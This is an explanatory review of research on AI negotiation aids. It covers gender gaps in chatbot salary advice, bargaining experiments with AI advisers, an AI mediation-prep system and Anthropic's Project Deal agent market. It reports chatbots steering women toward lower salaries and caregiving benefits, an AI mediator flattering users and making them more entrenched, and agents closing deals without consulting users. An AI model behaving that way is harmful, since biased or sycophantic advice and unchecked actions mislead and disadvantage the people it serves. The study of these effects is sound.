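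The models also gave men wider salary ranges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended ranges $60,596 wide for men and $53,704 wide for women. Born and colleagues take this as a sign that the models encouraged men to consider more outcomes. Men's higher targets may explain some of the difference, since a range of plus or minus 15 percent is wider in dollars around a higher target. The bottom of the range may matter more than its width, because a candidate could treat it as the lowest salary to accept. If Claude's ranges were centred on its targets, the men's range started about $12,500 higher than the women's.

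### How far the result depends on the cue

A chatbot can pick up a user's gender from cues other than a name. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of cue matters, using 14.8 million requests for health, legal and salary advice. Some requests gave the user's name, some stated the user's race or gender, and others followed an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person of that race or gender. In all three models, at least one cue led to higher recommended salaries for men and at least one other led to higher ones for women.

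This weakens any general claim that chatbots advise women to ask for less. It is less of a problem for the finding by Born and colleagues, who found a gap in the same direction whether gender was stated or signaled by a name. In tests by Tonneau and colleagues, the gender results from name cues never contradicted those from the majority of cues. But a chatbot with memory may infer a user's gender from past conversations, and a name-swap audit can't show the size or direction of the gap in that case. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each cue separately.

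Other evidence suggests that some newer models treat names evenly, at least in other tasks. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five models judge job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients who differed only in their names. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. The advantage a job applicant gained from being listed first was about as large as any demographic difference they measured.

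In the hiring tests, the models scored applicants from 1 to 5, ranked them or gave a yes or no. A shift from 4 to 3 is conspicuous, but a salary figure can shift by $1,000 without looking unfair. When asked about the most obvious tests, which repeated one application under different names, the models usually described them as checks for bias. Each request in the salary audits described only one person, so the comparison was less obvious. The two sets of results are compatible, but only testing can show whether the 2026 salary gaps persist in later models.

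### How an aid sets the agenda

A job offer usually covers more than pay, and a chatbot can influence which terms a candidate raises. In the first study by Born and colleagues, standard benefits such as health insurance came up about equally often for women and men, but less standard terms did not. Women received 80 percent of the mentions of childcare support and 69 percent of the mentions of parental leave. Men received 61 percent of the mentions of equity (shares or options in the company) and 89 percent of the mentions of work with clients.

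These percentages don't show how often a term came up. Childcare support would have the same 80 percent share whether ten answers mentioned it or a thousand. The second study avoided this problem by having each model rank the same 25 terms for every candidate. The models ranked 10 terms significantly higher for women and 14 significantly higher for men, with no significant difference for wellness programmes.

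Born and colleagues report these differences as odds ratios. Odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't, so a 30 percent chance means odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. The odds ratio is the odds that a term ranks highly for a woman, divided by the same odds for a man. A ratio above 1 means the models gave the term more priority for women than for men, and a ratio below 1 means the reverse.

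Suppose the models put remote work in the top five for 30 percent of men. An odds ratio of 2.32 means the odds rise from 0.43 for men to 0.99 for women, or about 50 percent of women. That is a large difference, but it doesn't make women 2.32 times as likely to get the advice. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for other terms, each starting from 30 percent of men.

| Term | Odds ratio, women to men | Share of women, if 30% of men |
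|---|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 | 50% |
| Parental leave | 2.26 | 49% |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 | 41% |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 | 39% |
| Salary increases | 0.75 | 24% |
| Severance package | 0.73 | 24% |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 | 21% |
| Equity | 0.61 | 21% |

Candidates can notice a skewed salary recommendation more easily than a skewed list of terms to ask for, because they can often compare the salary with advertised pay. *AI negotiation advice steers women toward caregiving benefits* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Ontario has required employers with at least 25 staff to include expected pay in public job advertisements since January 2026, and that 71 percent of postings in the province included pay information by June. Candidates have no similar way to check which terms a chatbot would have suggested to someone else. Each item on a woman's list may be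 sensible, so she has no reason to suspect that equity would have been higher on a man's.

Suppose a candidate values an extra day working from home at $3,000 a year and share options at $10,000 a year, and her new employer would grant whichever one she asked for. The chatbot lists remote work first, and she asks for the day at home and gets it. She earns the same salary as her male colleagues, so a review of salaries finds no gap. But by her own valuation she is $7,000 a year worse off than if she had asked for the options.

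Men can also lose from this. Wilson cites the Forbes contributor Kim Elsesser, who pointed out that the same stereotypes steer men away from caregiving. A new father who would have traded some pay for a longer leave may never ask for it.

### Whether the advice matches what people want

The models may be predicting users' preferences. If women on average care more about flexible work than men do, a list that starts with remote work will suit more women than one that starts with equity, and a human adviser might make the same guess.

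Born and colleagues asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each of the 25 terms with a family's breadwinner or its caregiver. The more people linked a term with caregiving, the more the models tended to favour it for women (the correlation had an absolute value of 0.71). This shows that the advice follows traditional roles, but it could still reflect men's and women's average preferences, which may follow the same roles.

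The users in the audit hadn't stated any preference or mentioned having children. Economists call applying a group's average to someone who has revealed nothing about herself statistical discrimination, even when the average is accurate. Preferences also depend on what people know. Born and colleagues cite research in which the gap between men's and women's preferences for family-friendly terms narrowed once the long-term cost in pay became clear. Advice that promotes flexible work without mentioning that cost could help maintain the gap.

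The defence is weaker still for the salary target, since few people would rather earn less for the same job. Geiger and colleagues note that women who negotiate aggressively often face discrimination for it, so a chatbot might reasonably recommend a lower figure to women as the safer request. But a candidate who is given only a number isn't told that she is giving up money to avoid discrimination, and she may prefer to take the risk.

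Salinas and colleagues accept that some people will consider such disparities justified, but argue that even a justified disparity should be chosen deliberately. A chatbot could avoid much of the problem by asking candidates what they want before ranking anything. It would then suggest flexible hours to anyone who says they need to collect their children at four, whether they are a woman or a man.

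### From advice to pay

None of the three audits followed a real candidate. The advice changes someone's pay only if they act on it and the employer adjusts the offer. Experiments with AI advisers show that people often override AI suggestions, and an employer with a fixed pay scale may offer the same salary whatever the candidate asks for.

The laboratory experiment on dividing $2 gives a rough estimate of how much of a gap in advice could remain after these steps: a little under a fifth. At that rate, the $15,915 gap in advice would become a pay gap of about $2,900 a year, and the $1,594 gap would become one of about $290. With annual raises of 3 percent, a pay gap of $2,900 in the first year would add up to about $33,000 over ten years.

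The effect in real salary talks could easily be larger or smaller. In the experiment, both sides saw the suggestion, while an employer doesn't see what the chatbot told the candidate. Higher opening demands also lead to more failed negotiations, so some of the men told to ask for $15,915 more might lose their offers.

The audits also gave the models less information than many real users would. Mentioning a written offer of $90,000, for example, gives the model the kind of number that removed most of the gaps in the tests by Salinas and colleagues. But Sorokovikova and colleagues point out that a chatbot with a memory may already know a user's sex and background from earlier conversations, so leaving them out of the request wouldn't necessarily help.

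The published version of *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* advises job seekers not to ask a chatbot for a specific salary. It suggests first finding out the going rate from pay-sharing sites or people in the industry, then using the chatbot only for wording, such as an email to the employer. This keeps the chatbot's number from becoming an anchor, but a chatbot that drafts the email can still influence which terms the email mentions unless the candidate has already chosen them.

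## Experiments that give bargainers an AI adviser

The salary audits recorded what chatbots recommend, but not what people do with the advice. To learn that, researchers have to give an AI adviser to people who are actually bargaining and examine their deals. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of help from the same language model with 243 people. Players preferred the kind that let them approve each suggestion, but groups earned most when they could let the AI act alone.

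### A game of coloured chips

The game comes from *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. For every other colour, the software gives each player a private value drawn at random between 10 cents and $1. Players take turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, and each player makes three offers. The other two decide privately whether to accept, and if both do, the software picks one of them at random to make the trade. The more a player's chips gain in value, the bigger the player's bonus.

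Suppose Ana values blue chips at 20 cents, Ben values them at 90 cents, and both value green chips at 50 cents. If Ana gives Ben five blue chips for five green ones, she gains $1.50 and he gains $2, for a combined surplus of $3.50. If she gets six green chips instead, the surplus is still $3.50, but $2 of it goes to her. Swapping ten blue chips for ten green ones would create a surplus of $7, so traders who cautiously swap fewer chips miss some of the possible gain.

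Each group of three played three games, one with each kind of help, in random order:

- The Advisor proposed a move and gave a reason. The player could submit the move, change it or ignore it.
- The Coach commented on a move that the player had already drafted.
- The Delegate made the move. The player could read its reasons but couldn't stop it.

Players chose at every turn whether to use the AI's help, and the other players couldn't see their choice. Each player had 60 seconds to make an offer, and the model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, took about 11 of those seconds to respond.

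### The help people liked and the help that paid

Zhu and colleagues scored each group by dividing its total gain by the most it could have gained without leaving any player worse off. They compared these groups with groups that had played without AI in the study by Qian and colleagues.

| Help available | Players who would choose it again | Offers made with its help | Average group score |
|---|---|---|---|
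| Advisor | 44% | 55% | 54.3% |
| Coach | 15% | 43% | 56.3% |
| Delegate | 19% | 49% | 62.1% |
| None | 21% | | 53.7% |

Access to the Delegate raised the score by 8.4 percentage points. If the Delegate made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 3 times in 100 (p = 0.033). But the researchers tested three kinds of help, which made it more likely that at least one would appear to work by chance. Correcting for this raises the p-value to 0.100, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The Advisor and the Coach had no detectable effect.

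The comparison with people who had no AI is also weaker than a randomised one, because those people took part in an earlier study, by Qian and colleagues. Qian and colleagues report a base payment of $4 for two games, while Zhu and colleagues paid $10 for three. The extra game may matter, since groups in the newer study averaged 55.6 percent in their first game and 61.1 percent in their third, although that difference could be chance. The earlier groups played with two, three or four colours, and the baseline seems to combine them all. The newer study's instructions to the model list four colours.

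Comparing the Delegate with the Advisor avoids these problems, because the same groups played with both. The Delegate did better by 7.8 points. The spread of the scores suggests a standard error of roughly 3.3 points, so the true gap could plausibly be between 1 and 14 points. This is decent evidence that the Delegate did better in this game, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

People who chose the Advisor often said they wanted help without losing control. They may not have known they were giving up money, because the instructions deliberately didn't tell them that the AI traded better than most people.

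### The human filter

Zhu and colleagues attribute the Delegate's advantage to a "human filter". When people could intervene, they ignored some suggestions and edited others, moving back towards the small, even swaps they would have made without help. AI-assisted offers involved 12 or 13 chips on average, compared with about 10 for offers people made alone, and the accepted ones created more surplus.

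In the Advisor games, players who asked for help with an offer submitted the suggestion unchanged 71 percent of the time. When they edited it, they made the trade smaller in 49 percent of cases and larger in 37 percent, and the average change was only about half a chip. The Coach had less influence. About 30 percent of its users changed an offer after reading its comments, and users kept 96 percent of their initial decisions to accept or refuse an offer, even when the Coach recommended the opposite.

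The filter describes the Coach games well, but it explains less of the gap between the Advisor and the Delegate. Players completed 158 AI-assisted trades with the Advisor, worth $3.20 on average, and 160 with the Delegate, worth $3.29. The Advisor's figure includes trades that people had edited, so editing doesn't seem to have lowered their value much. The gap was larger for offers that people made without AI, which led to 157 trades averaging $2.68 in the Advisor games and 186 averaging $3.11 in the Delegate games. By this count, those offers account for nearly nine tenths of the extra surplus in the Delegate games.

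Zhu and colleagues suggest that the Delegate's good offers improved the market for everyone, but the Advisor games had just as many good AI-assisted trades and no such improvement. The researchers acknowledge that skilled bargainers may have been more likely to play for themselves when the alternative was to give up control. People may also have delegated the difficult turns and kept the obvious bargains for themselves. Time pressure could have contributed, because players had to wait for the Advisor's suggestion and read it within their 60 seconds.

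Simulated groups of only AI players scored 59.5 percent. Groups with the Delegate scored slightly more, even though people made over half of the offers themselves. The difference may be due to chance, but the result makes it hard to argue that human involvement held groups back.

Improving the adviser might also matter more than changing how people use it. Qian and colleagues wrote a statistical program specifically for the game, and groups of copies of this program achieved 74 to 80 percent of the possible gains. That leaves more room for improvement than the 7.8-point difference between the Advisor and the Delegate.

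### How much approval limits steering

If a platform changed the model so that every offer it suggested gave away one green chip too many, about 39 percent of all offers from players with access to the Advisor would contain the full skew, because players asked it for help with 55 percent of offers and left 71 percent of its suggestions unchanged. With the Delegate, the figure would be 49 percent, because players couldn't edit its offers. The figure would rise to 100 percent if the platform made everyone use the Delegate.

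By this rough estimate, removing the choice to play without AI increases the platform's influence far more than removing the approval step does. A visible suggestion can have little influence overall because many people never ask for it, even if those who do ask rarely change it.

The players could also spot a bad suggestion more easily than most bargainers, because they knew exactly what every chip was worth to them and could work out whether a trade would gain or lose them money. People with injury claims don't have exact values to check an offer against, so approval may protect them less than it protected the players.

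The Advisor had no effect on the average result, but it may still have steered some players, as may the human conciliators in the €10 experiment. Zhu and colleagues didn't vary the suggestions at random, so their results can't be used to calculate an anchoring index. Their group score also leaves out how players divided the surplus. If Ana's adviser gets her a sixth green chip from Ben, she gains 50 cents, he loses 50 cents and the score stays the same.

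How the gains were divided matters because the Delegate was told to get as much as possible for its own player. It doesn't seem to have exploited the others. In the Delegate games, players who never used it to make an offer earned 21.8 percent of their group's possible gains on average, compared with 20.1 percent for players who did. This is only weak evidence against exploitation if the better bargainers were the ones who refused help. The other players also didn't know they might be trading with an AI, and might have been warier if they had.

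The Advisor may have influenced what people refused as well as what they offered. Its users accepted 40.3 percent of incoming offers, compared with 49.8 percent for players who had access but didn't use it. Reading the AI's reasoning may have made users more selective, or selective people may have been more likely to ask for advice. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly between users and non-users of the Coach or the Delegate.

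### Larger gains among executives

Yadvinder Singh Rana, a professor of cross-cultural negotiation, reports much larger effects from a study in which 120 executives negotiated a simulated business deal. He describes the results in *The Future of Negotiation*, a podcast episode from AI meets Negotiation Expertise. When only the buyer had a language model, buyers gained 48.2 percent more than sellers. When only the seller had one, sellers gained 40.6 percent more than buyers. When both had one, their joint gains were 84.4 percent higher than in negotiations without AI, and the two sides' gains differed by only 2.2 percent.

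These executives had far more help than the chip traders. They received two and a half hours of training in using a language model for negotiation and had an hour to prepare with it. They negotiated for 35 minutes, with one three-minute break when they could consult it again.

The 48.2 percent figure compares buyers with their opponents, so it does not mean that AI increased buyers' gains by about half. If a pair has $100 to divide and the buyer gets 48.2 percent more than the seller, the buyer gets $59.70 and the seller $40.30. The buyer's share is then 19 percent more than an even split would give. If buyers in this exercise usually did better than sellers even without AI, the AI contributed less than 19 percent.

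Rana explains the joint gains by saying that people use the AI to work out the other side's interests in advance, so they don't need to build trust or exchange as much information at the table. In AI meets Negotiation Expertise's *Why AI Gives Negotiators 48% Better Outcomes (Even Without Trust)*, he says that pairs with AI on both sides exchanged less information. But the summary of his paper in *The Future of Negotiation* lists a 28.7 percent increase in information sharing. If sharing increased, the joint gains could have an ordinary explanation, since people who tell each other what they want can find better trades.

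The sample is also small for such precise percentages. If Rana divided the executives equally between the four conditions, each condition had 15 pairs, and a few unusual deals could change the averages. If the executives without AI didn't receive comparable training, the results reflect the training as well as the AI. Rana advises sales and procurement teams on using AI, so he has a commercial interest in large gains.

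Even so, his results don't contradict those from the chip game. Zhu and colleagues gave every player the same help and measured the total gain, while Rana, in his one-sided conditions, measured who got more. An adviser that moves $10 from a seller to a buyer can change his measure a lot without changing theirs. An hour of preparation may also influence people more subtly than a suggestion during a turn. By the time executives sit down to negotiate, they may think of the AI's plan as their own, and they no longer have a particular suggestion to approve or reject.

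Duddu, Min and colleagues (2025) conclude that their findings challenge the assumption that AI is a superior way to prepare for negotiations. In *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?*, they gave 267 people either a specially built AI coach, ChatGPT or a traditional handbook. A handbook costs very little and is a tougher comparison than no preparation. People liked rehearsing with AI, but often found its guidance wordy and fragmented, which left some of them uncertain or overwhelmed.

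The timing of advice may also matter. Harvard's Program on Negotiation describes an experiment in which a coaching system called ACE identified people's mistakes after one negotiation and gave them feedback before the next. These people improved significantly more than those who received no feedback or a different kind of feedback. The Coach in the chip game had to comment on a single move while the clock was running, so its poor results don't show that coaching fails in general.

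### A trial with real sellers

Deng (2026), in *AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, registered a trial that could test the human filter in a real market. The plan was for 100 buyers to contact 2,000 sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods. For each type of product, a buyer selects four listings, and a computer randomly assigns one to each condition:

1. The buyer bargains without AI.
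2. The AI provides information, and the buyer writes the messages.
3. The AI provides information and writes the messages, and the buyer can't edit them.
4. The AI provides information and writes the messages, and the buyer can edit them.

Comparing the third and fourth conditions would show what happens when people can change the AI's words. If unedited messages led to larger discounts, that would support the idea of a human filter, in which people's changes make the AI's help less effective. If edited messages did better, people would be improving on the AI, perhaps because they noticed something about the seller that it did not account for. Comparing the second condition with the other two would show whether having the AI write the messages helps more than having it only supply information.

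The trial measures whether the seller lowers the price, and by how much. If a seller asks 1,000 yuan for a phone and agrees to 900, the discount is 10 percent. These measures don't require a sale, so an aid could score well by getting sellers to lower their prices even if the buyers never buy. They also treat a seller who breaks off in annoyance the same as one who politely refuses to lower the price, which could hide the harm done by aggressive messages.

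Deng registered the trial on 1 February 2026, about a month after the bargaining began on 30 December 2025. Registration normally stops researchers from choosing their measures after seeing the data, but registering after the start gives less protection. The registration lists 30 April 2026 as the planned end of the bargaining and contains no results.

### Showing the likely bargaining range

An aid can also influence a deal without proposing terms. *From Overload to Convergence* (Parmar and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested a display that shows which terms the other side will probably accept. Its 32 participants played tenants, and GPT-4 played the landlord. Each negotiation covered one, three, five or seven issues, with seven options per issue. Neither side could see how many points an option was worth to the other. The table shows five of the seven options for one issue.

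| Utilities included in the rent | Tenant's points | Landlord's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1: none | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Option 4: all except electricity | 55 | 65 | 120 |
| Option 5: all utilities | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| Option 6: all utilities and cleaning | 100 | 35 | 135 |
| Option 7: everything | 110 | 20 | 130 |

The display is a grid with a row for each issue and a column for each option. Options turn green if the landlord seems likely to accept them and they are good enough for the tenant. The software starts by treating all seven options as equally likely. When the landlord makes an offer, the software multiplies the probability of the proposed option by 0.8, of its neighbours by 0.4 and of the rest by 0.1, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100 percent. (It also makes adjustments for options outside the landlord's usual range and for inconsistent behaviour.)

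If the landlord proposes option 4, for example, these weights give it a probability of 40 percent. Options 3 and 5 get 20 percent each, and the other four get 5 percent each. If the landlord then proposes option 5, options 4 and 5 rise to about 43 percent each.

Without the display, tenants' scores held up with three issues but fell with five and again with seven, while with it their scores didn't fall significantly. Tenants who had the display also scored higher overall, as did the two sides combined. In seven-issue negotiations, the display brought agreements 12.4 points closer to the best available trade-offs. With one issue, where there is little to keep track of, the improvement was only 0.09 points.

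Everyone completed four negotiations without the display before using it. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai chose this order because people can't forget what the display has taught them, but it means practice could explain some of the improvement. A second group that negotiated eight times without the display would have shown how much people improve from practice alone.

The paper also describes the display as helping tenants without redistributing value, but its tests don't establish this. The tests covered the tenant's score and the combined score, which can both rise while the landlord's score falls. In the table, moving from option 4 to option 5 raises the tenant's score by 25 and the total by 10, but lowers the landlord's by 15. The design also encourages tenants to keep pushing for better terms, because a coloured bar beside the grid turns from red to green as the likely agreement improves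 for them.

An opponent could also exploit the display. If the landlord proposes option 1 twice in a row, the basic weights give that option a probability of 75 percent, and option 6, which has the highest total, drops to about 1 percent. The landlord might have accepted option 6 in exchange for a concession on another issue, but the aid would show the tenant almost no chance of getting it. GPT-4 couldn't see the display and wasn't trying to manipulate it, so the experiment didn't test how well the display works against an opponent who is.

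Eidenmüller (2024), in *Game Over*, thinks visible bargaining ranges could become normal and predicts that sophisticated negotiators will manipulate them to their own advantage, with large businesses benefiting most. This is a forecast without experimental evidence, but the landlord's repeated offer shows one way it could happen, and a company with thousands of leases would have many chances to practise the tactic.

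### Preparing people for mediation

Before a mediation, a mediator may talk to each person separately about what they want and how they might respond to the others. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, cite a survey in which 34 percent of mediators had no substantial conversation of this kind in civil cases and 61 percent had none in family cases. They built a system with GPT-4o to hold these conversations. They instructed it to ask questions and not to suggest solutions. They also told it to introduce itself as the person's mediator without mentioning that it was an AI, though it could say so if asked.

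In the first study, 38 students imagined a dispute with two roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty prepared with the AI for eight to ten minutes, and 18 prepared with a professional mediator. On a five-point scale, average trust in the mediator rose from 2.80 to 3.47 with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with a human. Confidence in a good outcome for everyone rose by similar amounts. The AI estimated the students' preferences more accurately than the human mediators did, with a root mean square error 36 percent smaller.

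But the AI praised or validated the student in 36.6 percent of its messages, compared with 18.9 percent for the human mediators. Students who had talked to the AI then rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, by an average of 0.20 points, while those who had talked to a human rated them as less important, by 0.36 points. Bergen and Kraus interpret this as a sign that the AI made people more entrenched. However, the groups were small enough that chance could explain much of the difference, and someone can care more about an issue without becoming less willing to compromise.

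In a second study with 22 students, the researchers told the AI to challenge vague answers and ask what might go wrong. They also made the system much stricter in checking each message before the student saw it, and it rejected 22.2 percent of messages, up from 2.6 percent. The share of messages with praise or validation fell to 16.8 percent. Students still became significantly more confident about negotiating, but their trust in the mediator no longer rose significantly. A less flattering adviser may be harder to trust, although a sample of 22 could easily miss a real increase. This study's results don't include the importance ratings, so they don't show whether students also became more flexible.

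None of the students went on to negotiate with their roommates, so neither study shows an effect on an agreement. But suppose one roommate would prefer guests on two evenings a week but could live with four, while another needs at least three. They can agree on three or four. If a chatbot keeps telling the first roommate that wanting a quiet home is reasonable, that person may decide to accept no more than two. No agreement would then be possible, even though the chatbot never suggested a number.

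## Anthropic's Project Deal, where agents closed deals without asking

Players in the chip game could let the Delegate make their moves, but only a few dollars were at stake and they could take over on the next turn. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market for people's own belongings, in which no agent checked with its user before closing a deal. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the market with its own employees for a week in December 2025. People whose agent ran on a stronger model got better prices. The evidence that the other users didn't notice their disadvantage is much weaker.

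### From interview to sale

Claude interviewed 69 volunteers from Anthropic's San Francisco office, each for less than ten minutes. It asked what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Their answers became the agent's standing instructions. Each person also had a $100 budget, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold.

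The agents bargained in ordinary sentences on Slack, a workplace chat service, and their users couldn't step in. Software chose agents at random, and the chosen agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned, which it could have avoided by asking him a single question. Anthropic says it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

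The same people and goods entered four markets at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people later met to exchange the goods. They didn't learn which market was real until they had completed a survey about all four.

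### What the stronger model was worth

Anthropic estimated the effect on prices from 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets. An Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Both gaps were statistically significant (p = 0.030 for sellers and 0.015 for buyers).

These gaps are large next to the median price of $12. If someone would sell a board game for as little as $8 and a colleague would pay up to $16, $2.68 is a third of the $8 surplus.

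Opus users also completed about two more deals than Haiku users. That may have mattered more than the prices, since the average person took part in only about five deals in each mixed market. An item was 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell if an Opus agent offered it, although chance could more easily explain this result (p = 0.057).

Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose whom to trade with. An Opus agent may have got a higher price by finding a more eager buyer, so the $2.68 may reflect skill at searching as well as haggling, though the seller benefits either way.

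A blog analysis by dgallitelli, which draws on Anthropic's technical appendix, breaks down the deals in the mixed markets.

| Seller's model | Buyer's model | Deals | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Opus | 115 | $18.63 |
| Opus | Haiku | 93 | $24.18 |
| Haiku | Opus | 104 | $18.84 |
| Haiku | Haiku | 52 | $19.69 |

The seller's model seems to matter only when the buyer's agent is Haiku, which suggests that a strong agent can protect a buyer from a seller's strong agent. But the four groups contain different goods, so a few expensive items could have produced this pattern. Anthropic's estimates avoid this problem by comparing each item with itself.

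### A bike for $65 or $38

One employee wanted a bike and had asked his agent to talk like a cowboy down on his luck. The agent announced that it could pay up to $100, a limit few human hagglers would reveal. A colleague's agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike that needed repairs, for around $75. The buyer's agent offered $55, the seller's agent suggested splitting the difference, and they settled at $65. Both agents ran on Opus. In another market, a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same person for $38.

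Each side in the $65 deal gave up $10, so the price was the midpoint of their opening figures. The buyer's first bid was already $17 more than the price Haiku got.

The sale of a lab-grown ruby shows the role of the opening price more directly. Opus asked for $60, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. Haiku asked for $40 and came down to $35. The opening prices already differed by $20, two thirds of the final $30 gap.

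Anthropic picked these sales as illustrations, and they are far from typical. The $27 gap for the bike is ten times the average advantage Opus sellers had.

### Did people notice?

In the survey, participants rated how fair each deal was on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. On a separate seven-point scale, satisfaction was 0.22 points higher with Opus, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

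Participants also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales their agents had made. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus set and 11 the Haiku set. Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* repeated the claim in its headline.

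The rankings don't support much of a conclusion in either direction. Seventeen out of 28 is 61 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 41 to 78 percent. That is consistent with no preference in the population, but also with three quarters of people preferring the stronger model's deals. With 28 people, at least 20 would have to prefer the same set for the result to be statistically significant. Even if 70 percent of all users preferred the Opus set, a study of this size would not find a significant result about half the time.

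People were also ranking whole sets of goods, so someone might prefer the market where they got a book they had wanted for years, even knowing they had paid $5 more for it.

The fairness ratings come from more deals, but they don't measure whether another agent could have got more. A seller who would have taken $30 for the broken bike can reasonably call $38 fair, and some sellers might even consider $65 less fair to the buyer.

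Averaging could also hide complaints, depending on how the survey labelled the ends of the scale. Suppose 1 meant unfair to the seller and 7 meant unfair to the buyer. A Haiku user who felt slightly cheated each time would answer 3 after a sale and 5 after a purchase. Those answers average 4, the same as the answers of a user with no complaints.

Anthropic's broader worry is still plausible. The participants could compare results from four markets, while an ordinary user sees only one. The bike's owner would receive $38 and have no way of knowing that a different agent would have sold it for $65. But this reasoning depends only on what users can see, so it would hold whatever the survey had found.

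### Why "negotiate hard" made no clear difference

Some employees wanted their agents to be kind to colleagues, while others told them to bargain hard and start with very low bids. According to dgallitelli, about 41 percent asked for an aggressive style. These instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid.

Sellers who told their agents to negotiate aggressively got about $6 more per item, but they had also given asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. To separate the effect of the instructions from that of the asking price, Anthropic looked at where each sale fell between the seller's asking price and minimum. For example, a $40 sale falls halfway between an asking price of $50 and a minimum of $30. Measured this way, the advantage of aggressive instructions shrank to about $1, which could be chance.

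This adjustment removes the effect of a high asking price, which can work as an anchor and may be the most effective part of hard bargaining. People who wanted a tough agent had already set high asking prices. Their goods may also have been worth more, which would explain both the higher asking prices and the higher sale prices. In either case, Anthropic tested only whether a tough manner helps once the asking price is set.

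The test wasn't precise enough to rule out a useful effect. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated 56 cents more than other buyers, with a p-value of 0.778. This implies a standard error of about $2, so the instructions could plausibly have saved buyers as much as $3.30 or cost them as much as $4.50. That possible saving is larger than the $2.45 buyers gained from having Opus, so dgallitelli goes too far in calling such instructions a placebo.

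Larger studies have found that an agent's instructions affect the outcome. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the agents then negotiated with each other about 120,000 times. Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals but got less from each one, while dominant agents got more when they reached a deal. In *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025), results also varied with who had designed the agent, even though the agents had no information about their designers.

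Effort may explain the difference. The competitors in the study by Vaccaro and colleagues could test and rewrite their instructions over several days, and were competing for prizes. Most of the Anthropic employees gave theirs in a short chat. Their instructions also applied to both buying and selling, and the goods were worth only a few dollars, which left little room for a negotiating style to improve the outcome.

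### Opening figures between agents

In principle, agents should be able to ignore an opening figure and bargain from their users' priorities. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested this with two agents negotiating the sale of a car. The deal had ten terms, including price, colour, warranty and delivery date, and the researchers randomly varied how much each side cared about each term. A buyer who cares mainly about price should give way on colour or warranty to get a cheaper car.

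The agents rarely bargained like this. In 123 sales of a sedan, the final price closely followed the first price proposed and had little to do with how much either side cared about price. Even when the researchers gave the seller a ranked list of the buyer's priorities, the seller usually identified them correctly in its reasoning, then tended to concede on them without getting enough in return. As a result, buyers did better and sellers did slightly worse.

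Cosentino and colleagues didn't assign the opening prices at random, so an agent that opened high might also have conceded less later. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, come closer to a causal test. They simulated sales of 161 items with and without telling the seller to open above its target price. The instruction led to significantly higher prices with all four models tested.

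In one example, the seller of an apartment opened at $2,550 and settled at $2,150 without the instruction. With it, the seller opened at $2,750 and settled at $2,450. The settlement price rose by $300 although the opening price rose by only $200, so the anchor probably wasn't the only cause. Telling an agent to use a tactic may make it tougher throughout the negotiation.

Warning the buyer about the tactic reduced the damage but usually didn't eliminate it. Models that reason at length before answering benefited more from the warning. One of them, QwQ, did as well on average as it had against a seller without the instruction.

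The researchers also had the agents fill in a satisfaction questionnaire designed for people. Buyers who faced a high opening price reported almost the same satisfaction as before, or slightly more, despite paying more. Takenami and colleagues suggest that the buyers counted the seller's concessions as a success. That explanation doesn't fit the apartment example very well, because the seller came down by $400 without the instruction and by only $300 with it. A model's answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence of how a person would feel, so they can't fill the gap in Anthropic's survey.

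The outcome also depends on who makes the first offer. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), agents generally settled on a higher price for a camera when the seller opened at $550 than at $520, and the average price was lowest when the buyer opened. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports a correlation between opening and final quantities in supply contracts of 0.911 when buyers opened and 0.164 when sellers did.

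The 0.911 correlation overstates how much the opening offer influences the outcome. There were two types of buyer with different private information, and within each type the correlation was only 0.31 to 0.35. Buyers who need more goods will ask for more and get more, even if the opening offer has no anchoring effect.

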